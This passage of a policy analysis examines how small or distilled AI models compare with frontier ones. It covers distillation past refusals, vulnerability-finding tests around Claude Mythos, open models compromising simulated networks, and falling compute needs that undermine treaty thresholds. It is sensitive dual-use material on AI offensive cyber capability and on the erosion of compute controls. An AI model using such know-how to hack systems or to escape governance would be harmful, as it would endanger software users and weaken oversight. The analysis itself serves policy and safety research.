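Distilling a closed model requires sending questions to its developer's service, which gives the developer some control over the process. It can close accounts that send questions in bulk, hide the model's full reasoning, or refuse to answer questions on certain subjects. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both screened requests with classifiers, programs that try to recognise dangerous requests. These are mainly meant to stop misuse, but they also prevent smaller models from being trained on the answers they block.

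K3 offers suggestive evidence of this. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* says Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably mostly Claude Fable 5, and cites a report that K3 is surprisingly weak at hacking for a model that codes so well. One proposed explanation is that Fable refuses hacking tasks, so K3 had no such answers to learn from. But another early test found K3 about level with GPT-5.5 at hacking, so it is uncertain whether K3 is weak there.

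The evidence from biology points the other way. Fable refused most requests in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, yet K3 scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on it. If Fable was the main teacher, K3 must have learned that skill elsewhere, perhaps from scientific text and practice on related tasks, so a teacher's refusals don't necessarily stop a student model from learning a subject.

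Observers disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The commentary calls it part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story", and adds that Moonshot would use distillation even if it helped only a little. In The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, says K3 challenges the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just topped an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, and imitation of Claude alone would not easily explain that result. The ranking is limited evidence, however, because according to the commentary K3 will probably do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

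The commentary's median guess is that K3 is six months behind the best closed models overall, with post-training closer than pre-training, partly because of distillation. It also includes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind. If distillation accounts for the whole difference between these estimates, a complete cut-off from the closed models would set Moonshot back by about two months. This is a crude calculation from two people's judgements, and repeated cut-offs could cause a longer delay, but it does not suggest that Chinese developers would be helpless without American models to distil.

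### Measuring the teacher's share

A direct experiment would train the same student several times and change only the teacher. The developer would keep the base model, problems, checker and reinforcement learning fixed, and use K2, K2.5 or K3 to write the solutions, with one further run using no teacher. Each student should get the same number of correct solutions, so that the effect of more data isn't mistaken for the effect of a better teacher. The developer should compare scores after reinforcement learning, because it might remove differences that remain after fine-tuning.

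If K2's student performed as well as K3's, keeping models above 10^25 FLOP from the public would hardly slow small developers down. A large, lasting gap would mean that restricting strong teachers meaningfully delays small developers. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues ran this comparison. An even cheaper version would be to train Little Dragon again without K3's explanations.

The limited evidence is mixed. When ByteDance prepared a reasoning version of Seed-Coder, the model's scores before reinforcement learning rose with the amount of distilled data, some of it from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that teacher models matter, at least at the start. But ByteDance deliberately used only a few thousand distilled examples, because it worried that more would narrow what the model explored during reinforcement learning, and it relied on that stage for further improvement.

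DeepScaleR also began from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is under the European threshold. Its developers estimated that applying DeepSeek's reinforcement learning directly would take at least eighteen times the computing they used, an estimate also far below the threshold. They did not try it, so nobody knows whether it would have reached the same score.

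## What a match on a narrow test does and does not show

VibeThinker-3B and Little Dragon got their scores on tasks that can be completed in a single answer and checked by a program. Much useful or dangerous work is not like that, so a match on a test can be weak evidence of how well a model would do the work. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the test covers the whole task or one step, whether it counts false alarms, whether the problems were new, how long the task is, and what the stated cost includes. All five points came up in an April 2026 dispute about AI that finds security flaws in software.

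### The AISLE test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Its finds included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two free operating systems. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied the same day in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reporting that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis.

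Fort took the one function (a self-contained piece of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added a note on what the function did and which data came from outside, and asked eight models to assess its security. Each model got a single question and no tools. All eight reported the flaw and rated it serious. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

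The OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning to see, and the models' results on it differed sharply. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning, and it also proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20b missed the flaw, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had judged the first flaw perfectly, described the code as robust.

"Small" is a loose description of these models. GPT-OSS-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token but has 120 billion in total, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. All eight were general or coding models, with no special training in finding flaws. The test is therefore better evidence of how little size matters for this step than of what specialised training can add.

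The FreeBSD test was also too easy to rank the models. All eight passed, so the results don't show whether any of them is as good as Mythos. Fort also did not run Mythos on the isolated function, so he compared his models' answers to a short question with Mythos's published results from a much longer search.

### False alarms

After Fort published, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and on 9 April added a re-run in which six models judged the flawed and repaired code three times each. All 18 answers on the flawed code were right, but 12 of the 18 on the repaired code wrongly reported a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired code correctly all three times, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 got it wrong all three times and gave false technical arguments for their answers.

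This makes the original eight out of eight much weaker evidence. A program that answered "flawed" to every question would have got the same score. Fort suspects that his prompt pushed the models towards finding a flaw.

False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 71 flawed functions, the repaired versions of those functions, and 200 unrelated sound ones. With the cut-off at a score of 0.5, the model flagged 15 per cent of the flawed functions and 6 per cent of the unrelated sound ones. At those rates, if one function in 200 were flawed, the model would find one or two of the ten real flaws among 2,000 functions and raise about 119 false alarms. It could hardly tell flawed functions from their repaired versions, scoring 0.56 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

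Mythos's record looks much better here, though it comes from different tests. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8 per cent of those reviewed. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the rest, so the overall rate may be lower. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos described about twenty bugs with "barely any false positives". He adds that earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, and he thinks this is because they had easier bugs to find.

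A low false-alarm rate can mislead too, because a model can achieve one by reporting almost nothing. A claim that one model matches another therefore needs to give both the share of reports that were right and the share of flaws found. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on 144 real flaws of one kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 88.9 per cent of its reports, the best rate of any model, but it found only 6.7 per cent of the flaws.

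### One step or the whole task

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by picking out the function. Fort lists this among his caveats and adds that his prompts often contained hints. He calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the selection helped. Semgrep, which itself sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole source file and simply asked them to find the flaw, eight times each. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 succeeded twice. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function seven times, but each time it reported something else first. The other three models nearly always missed the flaw. No model fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the FreeBSD function, three frontier models found the problem in all 24 attempts, and Alibaba's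 Qwen 3.6-plus found it in seven of eight.

The whole-file results show that Fort's test left out a part of the task that was hard for all the models. Since the frontier models did badly too, the results do not show that small models are worse than frontier ones.

Kimi K2's results show the same thing for a single model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, giving them the right file for each flaw, tools for reading it, and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in one, and Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists an identifier dated May 2025, so the score may belong to a much older model.) Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort gave it the relevant function, and had worked out part of the OpenBSD flaw. Given whole files,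 it submitted more suspected flaws than either of the other models, but none was the target.

Exploiting a flaw is a further step, which Fort tested only by asking the models how an attack might work. He found their answers plausible, but no model had to build or run an attack. He suggests that models like Mythos really are ahead at exploiting flaws. Later results from much larger open models support him. Two government institutes that evaluate AI jointly gave models 41 known flaws to exploit (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, with credit for partial progress, but achieved the most serious outcome on none of the flaws. The leading American models achieved it on 20 on average.

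### Letting software choose the code

Fort answers the objection about selection by saying that no sensible search hands a model a whole operating system. Software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, can split the code and give the model one piece at a time. Anthropic's own system first ranks files by how likely they are to contain flaws. Fort concludes that the advantage in this field lies in the system rather than the model. AISLE's business is building such systems, so it gains if customers believe this. But Fort published the transcripts, and a week later he tested the claim.

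Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a deliberately simple scanner that goes through every file in a code base. A model first writes a briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence. Three open-weight models took both the function test and the scanner test on the FreeBSD flaw, with three runs of each version:

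| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: false alarm after repair | Scanner on whole file: found the flaw | Scanner on whole file: false alarm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Across the three models, false alarms fell from four in nine to one in nine, while correct detections fell from nine in nine to six in nine. The scanner had the harder job, because it started from a file of 1,653 lines. But its false-alarm count covers only reports of this one flaw, so it leaves out anything else the scanner wrongly reported in the repaired file.

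Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's cheap gpt-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and he used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. One had apparently been in the code, unreported, for 26 years, though its severity was still undecided. He also ran the scanner on OpenBSD's kernel, but does not report that it found the harder Mythos flaw.

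In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated part of this on about 50 files with two small open-weight models. Both missed the FreeBSD flaw in the first full run. On repeats, Gemma 4 31B caught it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it 11 times out of 14. False positives were a bigger problem, as only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's first run was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut the 30 to five. When given the FreeBSD flaw separately, that stage kept it five times out of five.

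Fort seems to be right that the software around a model matters a great deal. Semgrep found that the share of flaws one model caught varied 6.5-fold depending on that software. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. But another company, Vidoc, got the same model to reproduce the flaw three times out of three with a coding agent, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

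A match on a narrow test doesn't show that a small model is enough on its own. The last step of Fort's scan used stronger assistants. De Wachter and colleagues confirmed 187 flaws in a search covering more than 4,000 projects, but conventional programs chose where to look, the small model only ranked the candidates, and stronger models and people checked them. In a test on 75 publicly known flaws, the ranking placed 16 repaired functions in the top 25 of their queues, where a random order would have placed 11. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* credits AISLE with six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws and Mythos Preview with one, but AISLE's commercial work combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained further.

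This matters for premise 1 of the challenge because a system that needs a large model for one step still depends on large models and, if those are closed, on their developers' permission. clearbluejar's extra stage suggests that small models could do some of the checking, although he still had to read the last five findings himself.

### Problems nobody has solved yet

Models can do well on published problems because those problems were in their training data. Fort's first article includes a harmless piece of code that looks dangerous. GPT-OSS-20b classified it correctly, while many larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly flagged it as dangerous. This is limited evidence for the small model's ability. The code comes from a well-known public exercise set that Fort thinks was almost certainly in large models' training data. The test also dates from May 2025, and newer Claude models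 pass it.

A tester who knows the answer can also give it away without meaning to. Fort knew which function to cut out, what background to supply and what to hint at. Even a fair rediscovery has some of this problem. The agent system in *Code-Augur* (2026), running on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours and only $1.39 to find a flaw that Mythos had reported first, but the system's developers already knew that the software project had a flaw worth finding. The 26-year-old FreeBSD bug is better evidence than any of the rediscoveries, because no one could have steered the scanner towards it.

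Success on new problems of one kind may not carry over to another kind. De Wachter and colleagues tried their method on smart contracts, programs that run on blockchains, and all 61 of its leads were false. Large models also perform unevenly. In Semgrep's August benchmark, Mythos found 13.9 per cent of the flaws and the open-weight Kimi K3 found 24.4 per cent, while about the same share of each model's reports were correct. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different matching rule, and could run it only inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw. Even with a fair set-up, the result would cover only one kind of flaw. It would not show that Kimi K3 is the better hacker, just as Fort's first test does not show that GPT-OSS-20b is as good as Mythos.

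### Longer tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several longer simulated intrusions. The main intrusion has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

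On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the long intrusion, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind closed models on the short tasks, and on the intrusion it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

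AISI treats the intrusion results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. In the joint test of Kimi K3 on the same intrusion, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished six and seven times.

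A longer task widens the gap between two models, probably because small differences in reliability compound with each step. If every step must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time finishes a 32-step task in about 72 per cent of attempts, while one that succeeds 93 per cent of the time finishes in about 10 per cent. Two models six points apart on a short test would therefore differ sevenfold in how often they finish the long task. Real steps are less regular, since a model can retry a failed step and, as the news site TechInformed points out, the later steps of this intrusion are longer and need more specialist knowledge.

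None of these open-weight models is small. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to tspi.at's *Colibri* (2026), and Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large. If models of that size fall further behind as tasks get longer, smaller ones probably do too, but AISI did not test any. Specialised training might make up part of the difference. De Wachter and colleagues cite CT0-Micro, a security model with about 4 billion parameters, which solved 21.1 per cent of the subtasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 7.6 per cent for its base model. Because this result covers only subtasks, it does not show how well the model would handle longer tasks.

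The lag has probably changed since July. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, beats K3 on the company's own hacking test. Closed models have also improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network with much better protection and no planted route in, though no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

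### The full cost

Fort's scans of both kernels and all the tests in his follow-up cost under $100 in model fees. gpt-5.4-nano costs $0.20 per million input tokens and more for output, so $100 buys at most 500 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but GPT-OSS-20b would need less than 4 × 10^18 FLOP to process that many tokens, under a tenth of the compute for the billion-token post-training run described earlier. This is test-time compute, so it would not count towards any of the training-compute thresholds.

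Fort's $100 leaves out the time people spent reviewing the findings. De Wachter and colleagues ran their search on three desktop machines priced at $4,000 to $7,000 each, but did not record what the stronger models and the human reviewers cost. They say they cannot tell whether a cheap search lowers the cost of each confirmed flaw. For contrast, they cite an OpenAI run that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,280 each. That price covers searching, checking and building working exploits, so it is not comparable to Fort's $100 divided by his number of bugs.

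Prices per attempt also don't account for differences in reliability. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the long intrusion cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. The best closed model finished seven times as often as Kimi K3, so K3 would be cheaper per success only if each attempt cost less than a seventh as much.

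Even that sum is correct only if a failed attempt costs nothing but money. This is true of a mathematics problem, or of a kernel that a program can test and discard. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may alert the network's defenders, but AISI's simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

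## How quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls

A capability that a small developer can't afford today may become affordable within a few years, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If a capability takes C0 FLOP to train now, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it takes

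C(t) = C0 / r^t

The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. If r is 10, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates of r from 3 to 60.

Rearranging the formula gives the time until a budget of C FLOP is enough, t = ln(C0/C) / ln r. A customer using all the chips allowed under the US rule of November 2026 could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, 43 times as much, would come within that budget after 3.4 years if r is 3, 1.6 years if r is 10, and 0.9 years if r is 60. The table adds some smaller budgets, with all chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

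| Budget | FLOP | Years at r = 3 | Years at r = 10 | Years at r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips under the November line, 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Draft treaty's limit on training | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s, one year | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Eight H100s, 90 days | 2.5 × 10^22 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| One A100, one year | 3.9 × 10^21 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

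The highest estimate of r is 20 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of four because they depend on the logarithm of r. One A100 would be enough within a decade even at the slowest rate, while someone with eight H100s would have to wait two years even at the fastest. These figures assume that r stays constant and is the same for every capability and budget size. The last assumption is probably wrong, which matters most for small developers.

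### What this does to a threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which Barnett has in mind, works only as long as dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the compute threshold are harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Once that amount drops below the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. As it keeps falling, small clusters that nobody monitors become large enough to train one.

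Lowering the threshold doesn't help with small clusters, because nobody sees what runs on them. Governments would also have to reduce the size of cluster that people may keep privately, which means tracking more chips in more hands. Barnett thinks this would eventually become infeasible, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100 is in roughly the same class as the best gaming cards, so the last row of the table gives an idea of when such a card could train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table doesn't show whether such a model would be catastrophically dangerous.

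Barnett still supports governing compute, and argues that governments should start early by tracking chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated. The paper's reasons are that continued algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse and that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. The treaty's limits on research might be enforceable while few people can advance frontier AI, but much less so once AI systems do the research.

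The capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to can change quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If r has been 3 since then, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at that time now needs about 8 × 10^23. If r has been 10, it now needs less than 5 × 10^22, which is below the Act's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

Whether that is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, as the Act's wording suggests, then models with 2024 abilities should no longer be covered, and the threshold should if anything rise as leading developers spend more. If it is meant to catch any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, it has to fall by a factor of r every year. A law with a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

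### Where the 3 and the 60 come from

Barnett's low figure comes from a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training. It relies on a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The researchers let each parameter and token count for more each year, and calculated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 64 after they updated the data.

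The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, the treaty's lead author, compared models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen or so score levels, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then drew a line through them. The slopes varied widely. The median slope corresponded to a 16-fold fall in compute per year and a weighted average to a 57-fold fall, which he rounded to 60.

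The weighted average depends heavily on one score level, 45. Without it, the average drops from 57 to about 25. The line at that level begins with Grok 3, an xAI model that used a great deal of compute, and falls about 30,000-fold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week after Grok 3 with far less compute, but methods had not become ten times better in that week. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, not 60, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for the year to September 2026.

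A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold fall per year. VibeThinker-1.5B beat DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest about ten months after R1 came out. Its training took at most 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, including its base model, compared with R1's 4 × 10^24. That is also a roughly 40-fold fall per year, but it is based on one contest and on two models picked because the smaller one won.

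The low end of Barnett's range, 3, therefore reflects how much pre-training improved, while the high end, 60, reflects catch-up, meaning how little compute others need to reach a score once somebody has reached it. Catch-up includes post-training, which the low estimate leaves out. It also includes distillation, and including it makes sense for a regulator worried about capabilities spreading. But the regulator can't use the high estimate to predict how soon a small developer would reach a capability that no large model has yet.

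In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these and other estimates and settled on a roughly tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The evidence is weak, according to the article, because few developers publish their training compute and the models behind some estimates assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make one of those estimated rates up to nine times slower. Developers also tune their models for popular benchmarks, so scores may improve faster than real usefulness.

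### Why r may be smaller for small budgets

If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, it would have fallen a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that changes to the algorithms alone could explain such a large reduction, and gives two further explanations.

Much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better design the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If these gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. This is below Barnett's range,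 although the study covers only pre-training on public data and uses fairly easy tests.

The other explanation is that some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, though that is far larger in scale than any experiment the researchers ran.

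If many improvements work like this, an r measured on large models will overstate the rate of improvement for someone with eight H100s, and the lower rows of the table will overstate what a small developer can do. Better data may not have this limitation, because a small developer can download a good dataset once it is public, and distillation was designed for small models.

### Training, running and fitting on a chip

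Discussions of "cheaper AI" often mix up three quantities that are all falling: the compute needed to train a model, the price of getting an answer from it, and the size of the chip needed to hold it. The formula above concerns only training compute.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's latest price figures. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman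 and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The figure of 13 is a fall in price, which also reflects faster chips, profit margins and competition, so it isn't an estimate of r, even though it is close to Epoch AI's guess of 10. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looks only at open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices to try to remove these factors. This reduces the overall price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year to about 3-fold. A low price for answers also doesn't mean that the model was cheap to train. An answer from GPT-5.6 Luna costs four hundredths of a cent, but OpenAI may have spent an enormous amount on training it, so a small developer may not be able to afford to train a similar model.

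Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the compute to train as the larger model it beat, but Scher notes that it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before answering. Part of the apparent progress in training therefore comes from a shift to test-time compute.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. Memory is the main constraint on what fits. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 50 billion parameters at half a byte each, with some room to spare. The estimated lag is based on benchmark scores, so it may well be greater for longer tasks or factual recall.

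Home computers can run models that match frontier scores within a year of their being set, but someone with a large cluster has to train those models first and publish the weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B fits on a gaming card, but training it on one A100 would have taken nearly 200 years. Barnett draws the same distinction for frontier models, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

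### The loss data of 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. Loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

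This is important evidence that progress at the frontier has sped up, but it doesn't give a value of r. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The company credits long-term research and investment in compute for most of it, and automation for a smaller part. If research was the main cause and the methods spread, r will rise for everyone, but small developers gain nothing directly if the main cause was larger runs.

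Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds Anthropic's loss curve and stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore a very poor guide to how fast the compute requirement is falling for small specialised models, which get most of their skill from post-training.

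OpenAI expects AI to contribute much more to this research and thinks many rapid advances in pre-training are conceivable as early as 2027. If that happens, the values of r estimated from 2012 to 2025 data could be much too low, and all the waiting times in the table too long.

### Do small budgets catch up?

The formula gives the time a small developer needs to match today's frontier, but the frontier will have advanced by then. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap will still close, because each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement.

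*AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a comparison of two developers that each start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget at that level, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The developer with the growing budget pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss peaks after about five years and then narrows, according to Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*.

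A simplified example shows why. In the scaling law above, no model can get its loss below E, so only the loss above E can shrink. Suppose it falls by 25 per cent a year for the rich developer and 15 per cent for the poor one. The gap between them is 21 per cent of the starting amount after five years, 14 per cent after ten and 4 per cent after twenty, because both have almost reached E by then. The rich developer's lead in compute keeps growing, at 3.6 times a year, to about 600-fold after five years and 370,000-fold after ten, but the extra compute reduces its loss by less and less.

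The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, and OpenAI's figures are good reason to doubt that. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. That difference of 0.15 separates a chatbot from a system that settles open research problems, though the later models also had much better post-training. OpenAI expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence close to the floor, which is nearly the opposite of that assumption. The recent acceleration also doesn't fit well with steadily shrinking returns, though a burst of new methods could explain it.

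Fogelson and colleagues (2026) show that the answer depends on whether the measure of capability has a ceiling. No model can score above 100 per cent on a benchmark, so once the leader nears full marks, everyone else can only catch up. Suppose instead that ability rises by one step with every tenfold increase in effective compute and has no upper limit. The rich developer in the example would then be 2.8 steps ahead after five years and 5.6 after ten, and the gap would never close. The MIT brief accepts part of this, noting that benchmarks have a ceiling and that in contests between opponents, the side whose compute keeps growing might keep pulling away.

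Dangerous tasks could either have a ceiling or be more like contests. A task has a ceiling if it is simply done or not done, such as giving correct instructions for making a known poison. Further progress by the leading models doesn't make a smaller model's success at such a task any less harmful. For these tasks, small compute budgets matter more each year, however far the frontier advances. Breaking into a network defended by a stronger AI is more like a contest, and a small model might fall further behind even while it improves.

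Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make the defenders' main argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An efficiency gain lets more people reach a given capability, but it also lets the largest developers do more with the compute they already have, so those developers will usually reach new capabilities first. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, also expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute.

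This gives compute thresholds a use that lasts even as algorithms improve. By regulating the largest developers, governments can see which capabilities are coming before small developers can build them, and the formula roughly estimates how much warning they get. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, they would have between two and eight years before someone with eight H100s could build it. But if the leading developer publishes the weights, others can use the capability at once. Murray reports that the MIT researchers also see such a period, which they call a "governance window", and want regulators to use it to develop stronger safety standards.

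The argument is strongest for broad abilities that need a great deal of compute, and weaker for a single skill that a developer can train directly. Little Dragon wrote fast kernels more reliably than any of the frontier models in its test. The comparison was unfair to those models, but a regulator watching them would not have seen that level of skill there first. The published values of r come almost entirely from general models and broad benchmarks, so they give no reliable estimate of how much warning, if any, governments would have about a narrow skill.

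## Which dangerous capabilities fit in a small model

A narrow skill matters to these rules only if it is enough to cause a harm they are meant to prevent. Some harms take one skill repeated many times, such as writing a convincing message, while others take dozens of skills and weeks of work with little help from a person. Today's small models can do much of the AI work behind fraud, part of what a biological attack might use, and very little of what automating AI research would take.

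### Fraud, fake media and disinformation

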